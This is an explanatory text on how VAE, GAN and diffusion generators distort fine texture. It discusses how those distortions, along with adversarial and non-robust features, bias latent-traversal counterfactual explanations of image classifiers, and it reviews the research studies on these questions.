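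Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5 percent of those in an image, that are enough for a network to recognize a class. They found such shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers trained on ImageNet, and most of them corresponded to textures. The shortcuts helped the networks classify new photographs that kept the usual textures but made them worse at classifying drawings and other renditions. A generated image with the wrong texture could cause a similar failure, even if it looks like a photograph.

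### Why a VAE blurs uncertain detail

A standard VAE decoder outputs an average image μ(z) for each latent code z and treats the real image x as that average plus random noise of fixed variance σ². The log-probability of the real image is then

log p(x | z) = constant − ‖x − μ(z)‖² / (2σ²),

so raising it means lowering the squared difference between the pixels, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains.

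The latent code is too small to record every hair. Imagine four neighbouring pixels in a patch of hair that are either (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1), with equal probability, where the code does not record which. The decoder has to choose one output for both cases:

| Decoder output | Squared error if the hair is (1, 0, 1, 0) | Squared error if the hair is (0, 1, 0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
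| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain grey has half the expected error of either sharp pattern, although real hair never looks like that. The generated patch has the correct average brightness but no stripes. A classifier filter that computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ would give 2 or −2 for real hair and 0 for the generated patch.

The same holds for any pixel. If the decoder outputs m, the expected squared error is

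E[(x − m)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − m)²,

where the expectation is over all images that share the code. The decoder can reduce only the second term, and the best choice is the mean, m = E[x].

*AVAE* (2020) applies this to an edge between a black area and a white one. If the code gives the edge's position with a normally distributed error, the best output is a smooth ramp. With a standard deviation of two pixels, brightness rises from 0.02 four pixels before the expected edge to 0.16 two pixels before, 0.5 at the edge, 0.84 two pixels after and 0.98 four pixels after. An edge that was perfectly sharp in the photograph is now spread over about eight pixels.

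Fine detail also contributes little to the total error. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave pattern ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) points out that coarse features therefore dominate the reconstruction loss, and a decoder that cannot reproduce everything loses the fine features first.

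Images along a traversal may be blurry even when the generator reconstructs the starting photograph sharply. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) distinguishes poor reconstruction from poor generation, and shows a VAE that reconstructs faces fairly clearly but generates blurry ones from new codes. A traversal that starts at a photograph's code and moves toward codes less like those used in training may therefore lose texture, and that loss alone may change the classifier's score.

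Later designs reduce the blur. PixelVAE, which *Image Generation Models* describes, predicts each pixel from the code and the pixels already drawn. Once it has drawn one light hair, it can make the next one dark instead of averaging the two. But it samples each pixel from the predicted probabilities, so the same code can produce different textures. A researcher would have to score several images per code to separate the effect of moving along the path from random variation.

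### How upsampling affects a GAN's fine detail

A GAN avoids plain grey hair because its discriminator would easily classify it as generated. The generator has to produce some sharp pattern, but the fine detail often has the wrong statistics, partly because of how the generator enlarges its images.

Most image generators start with a small grid of values and enlarge it several times, a process called upsampling. Bilinear upsampling fills the gaps with averages, so a step from 0 to 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 1. Nearest-neighbour upsampling repeats each value. Zero insertion puts zeros between the values, so a uniform area of 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the finest pattern a row of pixels can hold. Reshaping interleaves values from several smaller grids to build the larger one. The filters in the next layer can sharpen or smooth the result, but their input differs greatly between these methods.

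Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested a GAN's generator without a discriminator. They paired ten images with ten random codes and trained the generator to reproduce each image from its code, using squared pixel error as the loss. One set of images contained artificial patterns with equally strong low and high frequencies, and another contained small photographs of faces. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher values mean a closer match.

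| Upsampling | Artificial patterns | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 30.7 | 40.9 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Reshaping | 38.6 | 42.3 |

On the artificial patterns, the bilinear generator never properly learned the high frequencies, and its squared error was about 56 times that of the generator with zero insertion. On faces, which have much less high-frequency content, its error was between five and six times as large. Generators with zero insertion or reshaping learned low and high frequencies at about the same speed but tended to leave checkerboard patterns.

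Schwarz and colleagues then added a loss that compares the logarithms of the frequency strengths, so that errors in weak frequencies count for more. The checkerboards largely disappeared, which shows that the filters can correct these patterns when training penalizes them. The bilinear generator improved little on the artificial patterns, so missing detail seems harder to correct than excess detail.

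To test the discriminator separately, they removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's feedback. This feedback corrected the strong high frequencies in the artificial patterns about as quickly as the low ones, but it was poor wherever a frequency was weak, as high frequencies are in natural photographs. The discriminator's downsampling steps also left artifacts in the images.

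These faults persisted in complete GANs. Schwarz and colleagues trained a simple detector to distinguish StyleGAN2's pictures from photographs using only the frequency strengths of each image. Its accuracy was 92 percent for both cats and dogs and 99 percent for faces. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling, which tends to produce too little fine detail, yet its pictures had too much power at the highest frequencies. Adding a second discriminator for the frequencies lowered the detector's accuracy to 80 percent for cats, 66 percent for dogs and 94 percent for faces, but worsened a standard measure of image quality in all three cases.

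Other measurements also show that GANs distort fine detail as well as losing it. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) finds that faces from ProGAN and StyleGAN generally differ more from photographs at higher frequencies, and that each generator has its own pattern of error. *CAMME* (2025) shows GAN images with energy spread into the higher frequencies.

Some training methods deliberately leave fine detail unsupervised. In *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) argue that discriminators are too sensitive to high frequencies, which makes it harder for the generator to learn the content of the image. They filtered these frequencies out of both real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator. For one GAN trained on faces, this improved the standard quality score by 42.5 percent. They report that the generator matched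 the high frequencies of real images no worse than before, although a gap remained. A better quality score is therefore not evidence that a generator reproduces the fine cues a classifier uses.

### What diffusion models change

Diffusion models, which are neither GANs nor VAEs, produce much more convincing pictures, but recent measurements still find errors in their fine detail. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, measured how quickly power falls with frequency f by fitting the formula

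P(f) ∝ f^(−α).

Real photographs had an α of about 2.19, compared with 2.59 for images from DeCo, a recent diffusion model that generates pixels directly. This difference of 0.4 means that if the two have equal power at one frequency, DeCo's images have only about 40 percent as much power as real photographs at a frequency ten times higher.

Lin and colleagues then continued DeCo's training with a discriminator, as in a GAN. This lowered α to 2.24 and more than doubled the power at high frequencies. Sharpening DeCo's original pictures with a filter tuned to give a similar spectrum improved their overall realism much less. So realism depends on the patterns that fine detail forms as well as the amount of it.

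The same method added almost no high-frequency power to images from two latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The decoder did not change during training, and in one of the models its fine detail responded only weakly to changes in the code. A better diffusion model therefore may not help a traversal if the decoder limits the texture.

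The sampling procedure also affects fine detail. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports that a standard deterministic procedure produces too much coarse structure and too little fine detail, while a standard random one produces too little power at every frequency. Two traversals that use the same diffusion model but different sampling procedures could therefore give a texture-sensitive classifier different inputs.

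In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from 13 text-to-image diffusion models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. Classifiers given only depth maps, which keep a scene's structure but remove its texture, came fairly close to the accuracy of classifiers trained on photographs. Classifiers given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels fell much further short. When the prompts were simple class names, newer generators tended to give worse results than older ones, even though their images matched the prompts better. The experiment shows that generated and real textures differ in ways that affect classification, although it reverses the setup of a traversal, in which a classifier trained on photographs scores generated images.

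Some explanation methods treat this detail as dispensable. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) search for counterfactual images with a latent diffusion model to focus the search on meaningful content, and let the decoder fill in what they call "unimportant, high-frequency image details". This is sensible for producing a readable picture, but an explanation should also help determine whether those details matter to the classifier.

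### How lost texture moves the measured boundary

Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a cat, using the logit

2L + 3H − 2.5,

where L is the strength of the coarse evidence, such as the outline, and H is the strength of the fine texture, such as the fur. A positive logit means "cat". A photograph with L = 1 and H = 1 scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, a confident "cat".

A generator reproduces the outline exactly but smooths away the fur, so H = 0. The copy scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the classifier labels it "not cat" before anyone has moved the latent code.

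The traversal then strengthens the outline. With H fixed at 0, the logit is 2L − 2.5, and the decision flips at L = 1.25. The researcher would conclude that the animal's outline was slightly too weak for the classifier. The photograph has H = 1, so its logit is 2L + 0.5 and the threshold is L = −0.25. If outline strength cannot be negative, weakening the outline alone could not make the classifier reject this photograph.

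In general, the measured threshold is L = 1.25 − 1.5H, so a partial loss or an excess of texture also moves it:

| Texture H in the generated image | Logit at L = 1 | Value of L at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (too much) | 3.1 | −0.55 |
| 1 (as in the photograph) | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

In every row, the traversal correctly shows the logit rising by 2 for each unit of L. It can therefore show that the outline matters while putting the threshold in the wrong place. As in the three-pixel example, it doesn't reveal the stronger cue, which here is the texture. If the classifier counted fur only inside a cat-shaped outline, the logit would contain a term such as L × H, and the loss of texture would change the slope too.

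A VAE whose images grow blurrier along the path causes a different error. If L stays at 1 while H falls from 1 to 0, the decision flips when H drops below about 0.17. The images on either side of the flip would show the same cat, slightly blurrier in the second. A researcher looking for a change in the animal might pick out an irrelevant difference.

The photograph scores 2.5 and its generated copy scores −0.5, a shift of 3. The scores alone don't identify the cause, since a missing object could produce the same shift as lost texture. Swapping individual frequency bands between the two images can help locate the cause.

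### When the loss matters

The effect of losing texture depends heavily on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests with ResNet-50 networks trained on five medical and five remote-sensing datasets. The medical classifiers depended more on colour, except for one trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Weakening the texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells and little effect on images of retinas and skin. The remote-sensing classifiers, which sort aerial and satellite pictures into classes such as fields and residential areas, lost a lot of accuracy when the texture was weaker. A blurry VAE that keeps the colours of broad areas could therefore work fairly well for a skin-lesion classifier and badly for a farmland classifier.

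Classifiers trained on images full of texture do not always use fine texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on tissue slides, fabrics, types of ground and other images where texture should identify the class. The classifiers based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain features such as shading and camera effects, and mild blur hardly changed their accuracy. When the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10 percent, so the finer detail had been useful but underused. A traversal with a slightly blurry generator could therefore represent the original classifiers quite well but poorly represent those trained without the lowest frequencies.

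How much a classifier relies on texture and fine detail depends on its training, even when the photographs and the network's design stay the same. Yin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images, or training on adversarial examples, made networks less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest ones. The modern training methods that Burgert and colleagues tested also made ResNet-50 less dependent on texture. A generator that is adequate for one version of a classifier may therefore be inadequate for another.

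To change a classifier's decision, the generator's error must also affect something the classifier measures. The detector that recognized 99 percent of StyleGAN2's faces used only the highest frequencies, and a classifier that detects glasses may not use those frequencies at all. But if a classifier distinguishes types of skin by their pores, a much smaller error at the scale of a pore could change its decision.

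## Changes that flip the classifier outside the generator's range

A search over latent codes and a search over pixels can start from the same photograph and reach the decision boundary in very different places. Comparing them shows what a traversal misses. A precise comparison is hard with photographs because nobody knows exactly which images belong to the data manifold, so the clearest experiment uses a manifold that the researchers built.

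### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a data set called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. The program that draws these letters takes a letter, a font and six numbers for the transformation, and it is a perfect generator for FONTS because it can draw every image in the data set. No such program exists for handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or celebrity faces (CelebA), so Stutz et al. approximated the manifold for each with VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder also trains against a discriminator.

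They then searched for errors in two ways. Each search took up to 40 steps from several random starting points to increase the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), and stopped when the decision changed.

- The pixel search could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They ran it on 1,000 test images.
- The latent search could change every number in the latent code by up to 0.3. They ran it on 2,500 test images.

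The latent search used a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN trained only on 5s should generate only 5s, so if the classifier labels one of its images "6", the classifier is wrong. Stutz and colleagues call such an image an on-manifold adversarial example. The manifold is exact for FONTS and approximate for the other data sets.

"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold by finding, for each altered letter, the closest image that the letter program could draw in the same font. This was almost always the original image, so the distance from the altered letter to the manifold was about as long as the whole alteration. The alteration therefore ran almost perpendicular to the manifold. (If the distance were 99 percent of the alteration's length, the component along the manifold would be only 14 percent, by Pythagoras'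 theorem.) The result was the same for digits, with a flat surface through the 50 nearest training images as a rough substitute for the manifold.

The important finding is that the classifier's decision changes after a limited step in these directions. The angle alone is not very surprising, because a random direction in a 784-pixel image is also almost perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface. On average, only 6/784 of its squared length, or 0.8 percent, lies along the surface.

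Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained classifier is right about nearly every image on the manifold, so its loss is close to zero everywhere on that surface. If the loss is constant along a surface, any gradient must be perpendicular to the surface. The generator's Jacobian removes this perpendicular part, so a latent search has almost no gradient to follow.

On-manifold adversarial examples exist for all four data sets, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, the pixel search succeeded on nearly 100 percent of images regardless of the classifier's accuracy. On digits and clothing, searches that used the classifier's own gradient could succeed on 80 percent of images or more, but alterations computed for a different network could succeed on 10 percent or fewer. The pixel limit of 0.3 is almost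 a third of the brightness range, so these rates do not apply to invisible changes.

The two kinds of error also respond differently to more training data. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and the latent search succeeded less often, but the pixel search succeeded almost as often as before. More training data should therefore reduce the number of odd flips in traversals, though the boundary in pixel space may be as close as before.

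The on-manifold examples for digits and clothing had visible changes, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover, but a person would still call them an 8 and a pullover. These pictures help explain the classifier's mistakes, but they don't show what distinguishes the classes. The VAE-GANs were too crude for faces, and most of the face pictures were unrealistic.

Stutz and colleagues also tried a single VAE-GAN for all classes. This is closer to what a counterfactual traversal needs, because the traversal must move from one class to another. Even with a smaller limit of 0.1 on latent changes, some images changed their true class, so a flip in the classifier's prediction was not always a mistake.

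### Latent and pixel searches on photographs

Later experiments complicate the claim that flips are harder to find among generated images. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of search on digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. They also trained classifiers on the altered images from each search (adversarial training). The table shows each classifier's accuracy after each search, so a low number means the search usually found an error.

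| Images | Classifier's training | Unaltered images | After pixel search | After latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Against pixel changes | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | Against latent changes | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel changes | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against latent changes | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
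| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Against pixel changes | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | Against latent changes | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The digit classifier trained against latent changes gives the clearest evidence that traversals can miss changes that flip a classifier. A search through pixels almost always finds an image it misclassifies, although a search through latent codes almost never does. Conversely, classifiers trained against pixel changes still make many errors on generated images.

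The table does not show which kind of flip is easier to find, because the limits on the two searches are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, for example, the pixel search could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and the latent search could change the code by up to 0.1, but a small change in the code can change the picture a lot. Some of the errors after the latent search may also come from imperfect reconstruction of the photograph.

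Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 without a generator. They limited all changes to the same length and restricted the search to either the 500 directions in which the training images vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 12 percent in the first search and 22 percent in the second, compared with about 5 percent when all 3,072 directions were available. The classifier was vulnerable in both groups of directions, and somewhat more so where natural images vary a lot. But a small change along the high-variance directions may not look natural, because 500 common patterns can combine into one that no photograph contains.

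Taken together, the two studies show that a search restricted to generated images can miss nearby flips and still end in meaningless ones.

### Whether the hidden changes carry information about the class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the changes outside the generator's range are not numerical accidents but real cues that occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them. If so, a generator that leaves them out loses something of interest.

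"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the small change to each image that lowers it most. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

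Suppose photographs of cats contain a faint pattern that makes each of 10,000 pixels 0.01 brighter or darker, and photographs of dogs contain the reverse pattern. If each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, nobody can see the pattern. But a network that combines all 10,000 pixels reduces the random error to 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, a fifth of the signal, so it can use the pattern to identify the class very reliably. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern.

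A VAE's training objective only weakly favors reproducing such a pattern. Leaving it out adds 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 to the squared reconstruction error, while the other variation contributes 10,000 × 0.2² = 400.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea with images that look mislabelled:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They made a small change to the image so that an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat".
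3. They added the altered image to a new training set with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

If the small changes were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than guessing. The table gives its accuracy on small photographs and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

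| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row, where the rule for choosing the new class is fixed, is more convincing although its numbers are lower. When the new class is random, the small changes may also strengthen visible features slightly, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a classifier can gain a little accuracy this way. When the rule is fixed, every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, so correct answers have to come from the faint patterns.

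The experiment shows that faint patterns are enough to train a fairly accurate classifier. With the fixed rule, the new classifier learned these patterns even though visible shapes also predicted its training labels. But the experiment does not measure how much the original classifier relied on faint patterns for any particular photograph.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which make explanations look sensible by imposing "priors", meaning assumptions about what an explanation should look like, hide predictive features that ordinary classifiers use. A generator imposes such a prior. If it omits the faint pattern in the cat example, every traversal will show the decision depending on ears and fur, even if the classifier also uses the pattern on every photograph it receives.

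### The reply and a rival account

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features only in supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce given labels and will learn any pattern that correlates with them. Li and colleagues think a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels.

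They made one set of images that kept only the non-robust features of CIFAR-10 and another that kept only the robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching different versions of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise with a diffusion model (neither a GAN nor a VAE). A simple classifier sorted the images using what each network had learned, and they divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images.

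The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The original work, which used labels only, had nearly equal scores of 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They also found that adversarial examples often fool networks that have a different design but were trained the same way, and rarely fool networks trained in a different way.

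This is a good argument against treating the faint patterns as part of what makes a cat a cat, but a weaker one for leaving them out of an explanation. Most classifiers that people want to explain learned from labels, and an auditor hopes to find the shortcuts that such a classifier uses. If networks that learn by restoring images make little use of these patterns, image generators may omit them too, although Li and colleagues measured what the networks had learned, not which patterns appeared in generated pictures.

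A third explanation is that features inside the network interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to share neurons, which causes the interference. It is normally small because only a few features are active at once. But if a change to the image activates 1,000 features by 0.05 each, and each overlaps with the "cat" feature by 0.05, the "cat" feature rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5, although the image contains nothing new that resembles a cat.

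Gorton and Lewis studied small artificial networks that represent 100 features with only 20 neurons. They found that more superposition made these networks easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so they relied on indirect evidence there. A tool that separates a network's activity into individual features worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18.

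They suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled images because the altered images activate useful combinations of features. If so, a generator that cannot draw these combinations loses less information about how the classifier treats ordinary photographs, which would rarely contain them. The traversal would still not show how easily someone could fool the classifier on purpose.

Each explanation can be true of different examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". An adversarial example outside the generator's range therefore does not necessarily show that the generator has left out a useful cue.

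### Faint cues in unaltered images

Adversarial examples involve deliberate changes, so a user might reasonably ignore them if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for the effect of faint cues in ordinary photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Result | Number of photographs | Share |
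|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the ordinary classifier right | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the adversarially trained classifier right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Both wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

One experiment removed high-frequency content from the images to test the suspicion that fine detail had helped the ordinary classifier in the second group and misled it in the third. In the second group, strong filtering reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100 to 23.7 percent. In the third, milder filtering raised it from 0 to 31.8 percent. On photographs that both classifiers had got right, the same milder filtering reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100 to 85.1 percent.

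Part of this contrast comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the groups. If a classifier is wrong about every image in a group, any alteration can only improve its accuracy on that group, and many of these images probably lie close to the boundary. This may also explain why, in the same study, cropping 2 percent from the edges corrected about a third of the images in the misled group but caused about as many new images to enter it. Even so, the filtering changed the classifier's decisions on hundreds of real photographs by removing detail that a generator might also lose.

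Zhang and colleagues then combined the fine detail of a misleading photograph with the coarse content of another photograph. The new image received the original wrong label in only 0.17 percent of cases. When they recombined the detail with its own coarse content, the wrong label returned in 99.9 percent of cases. Fine detail therefore affected the decision mainly when combined with its original coarse content. This means a generator has to produce the right amount of fine detail and also make it fit the rest of the picture the way it does in photographs.

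Medical images contain similar cues. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical data sets, using 32 by 32 pixel images and changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The new classifiers, trained only on apparently mislabelled images, reached 59 percent accuracy on tissue slides (guessing gives 11 percent) and 82 percent on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (guessing gives 50 percent).

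Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to discourage classifiers from relying on faint cues. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 76.1 percent on unaltered tissue slides, but rose from 24.9 to 45.8 percent on slides with added noise, blur, compression and other faults. Relying on faint cues seems to improve accuracy on unaltered images and reduce it on altered ones. A hospital that tested its classifier only on clean generated slides could miss both effects, and a new scanner or compression setting might then change diagnoses unexpectedly. The study used artificial faults and very small images, so the size of the effect in a hospital is uncertain.

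### Searches without a fixed generator

Some methods replace the fixed generator with another constraint that keeps the search away from meaningless changes. Each of these constraints can also exclude some changes that flip the classifier.

The simplest alternative is to search the pixels directly, but only for a classifier adversarially trained to resist small changes. Faint patterns no longer flip such a classifier easily, so the search has to make larger changes, which are more often visible and meaningful. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) for evidence that counterfactuals become more meaningful as a classifier becomes more robust.

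This approach uses the classifier's training as the constraint instead of the generator, and the search can still reach every possible image. But the training produces a different classifier, usually a less accurate one. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.2 percent of photographs correctly, a mildly robust version 70.4 percent, and a more robust one 62.8 percent. On 14.3 percent of photographs, only one of the ordinary and mildly robust versions was right. If the ordinary version is in use, explanations of the robust one may leave out the cues behind many of the ordinary version's decisions.

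Counterfactual training also cannot explain an existing classifier, though it is a sensible way to build a new one that is easier to explain. It generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning and penalizes those that differ from real examples of the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues report that this reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90 percent on their measure.

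**Diffusion guided by a robust classifier.** Diffusion models, which are neither GANs nor VAEs, can alter a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise step by step. To steer the result towards a class y, the method adds two gradients at each step:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and pulls the image x towards realistic pictures. The second comes from the classifier and pulls it towards the target class. However, ordinary classifiers work badly on the noisy intermediate images. According to Oueslati and colleagues, a method called DiME avoids this by estimating a clean image at every step and giving that to the classifier, but it needs about 1,800 steps per counterfactual.

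Another method, DVCE, uses a cone projection. It rotates the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier, which tends to point towards visible changes, to within a fixed angle of the gradient of the classifier under study. With an angle of 30 degrees, a small step still achieves at least cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the greatest possible rise in the studied classifier's score. The step therefore moves the image towards the boundary, but the adversarially trained classifier influences which of the many suitable changes appears.

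Without the fixed generator, the possible changes depend on which images are realistic under the diffusion model and which cues the robust classifier responds to. A cue that the robust classifier doesn't use may never appear, even if the classifier under study relies on it. The noise also erases fine detail, which the diffusion model then redraws, so the explanation can lose the photograph's original texture.

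**The classifier's own energy function.** Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, wanted to explain a classifier without using a second model. In one example, they try to turn an image of a 9 into a 7 for a digit classifier that is more than 90 percent accurate. A search for the closest image that the classifier labels a 7 produced one that still looked almost exactly like the 9. A search for images the classifier is certain about produced something like an adversarial example. A search through a VAE's codes produced a convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a high probability of being a 7, so its scores can't be used to pick out the convincing one.

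Their method, ECCCo, asks what the classifier itself has learned about 7s. It defines the energy of an image for a class as the negative of that class's logit, and treats images with low energy as more typical:

p(x | y) ∝ exp(logit of class y for image x).

One can sample from this distribution by starting from random pixels and repeatedly taking a small step that raises the logit, adding a little noise each time. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it resembles images drawn from this distribution, and plausible if it resembles real images of the class. ECCCo's search lowers the energy of the counterfactual while moving it into the target class. It also penalizes changes to the original image and penalizes images for which the classifier cannot rule out other classes. If the classifier has learned a poor representation of a 7, the counterfactual should look unlike a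 real 7.

The energy contains information that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 2 and 1 as for logits of 7 and 6, yet the energy of the first class is −2 with the first pair and −7 with the second. If a classifier added 5 to every logit whenever the background was dark, the background would have no effect on its probabilities or decisions, but ECCCo would favor counterfactuals with dark backgrounds. Ordinary classifier training doesn't prevent this, because it only rewards correct probabilities. The energy can therefore steer the search toward cues that play no part in the decision and away from cues that do.

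**A mirror in the classifier's feature space.** Many classifiers first turn an image into a list of features z and then compute each logit as a weighted sum of them. Among the features, the boundary between two classes is then perfectly flat, however curved it is among the pixels. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, treat this flat boundary as a mirror. If d is the distance from the image's features to the boundary, with a sign for the side they are on, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, their method, Mirror-CFE, moves along

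z − 2kdn,

where k increases from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach their mirror image, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. This path goes straight to the nearest boundary point in feature space, whereas the geodesic paths described earlier follow the generator's range.

The method still needs images, so Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network to generate them from features, with a discriminator to make them realistic. The classifier now determines the path, but the images along it still come from a generator. During training, they penalized images whose features differed from the requested ones and added a second penalty to keep distances between images proportional to distances between features. When they used a simpler penalty for differences from the original photograph, the network learned to add invisible noise that changed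 the classifier's decision.

The remedy worked only partly. For digits, the first image past the boundary showed small, sensible changes to the strokes. For two of the three clothing pairs and for blood cells, Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first image as adversarial, and visible changes appeared only further along the path. Yet 99 percent of these first images for clothing and blood cells passed their test for adversarial changes, which blurs each image and checks whether it keeps its new label. A flip can evidently survive blurring and still have no clear meaning for a person.

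The larger generated images were blurry. Chowdhury and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier's final features do not contain fine detail, so they passed detail from earlier layers directly to the generator. The final features may not preserve enough detail to redraw a cat's fur, but earlier layers could still have used the fur to compute those features. The generator then has to fill in how the fur changes along the path, and it may not change the detail that moved the features.

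### Realistic explanations and faithful explanations

These methods reflect a disagreement about what an explanation is for. Some researchers want explanations to involve only images that the classifier could plausibly receive. *Counterfactual Training* gives a good reason, using the example of a bank that rejects a loan application. A useful explanation should tell the applicant how to become more like people who repaid their loans. An impossible combination of income and debt that happened to fool the classifier would be useless to the applicant and harmful to the bank. Similarly, a radiologist gains little from learning that a pattern no scanner produces would change the classifier's diagnosis.

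In their earlier work on ECCCo, Altmeyer and colleagues argue against using a second model to supply realism. A VAE that has learned to draw good 7s will tend to produce one even if the classifier has learned only roughly what a 7 looks like. The convincing image then reflects the quality of the VAE, and it may lead a user to trust an unreliable classifier. The work of Anders and colleagues implies that, in the extreme case, two classifiers with very different gradients can produce identical traversals.

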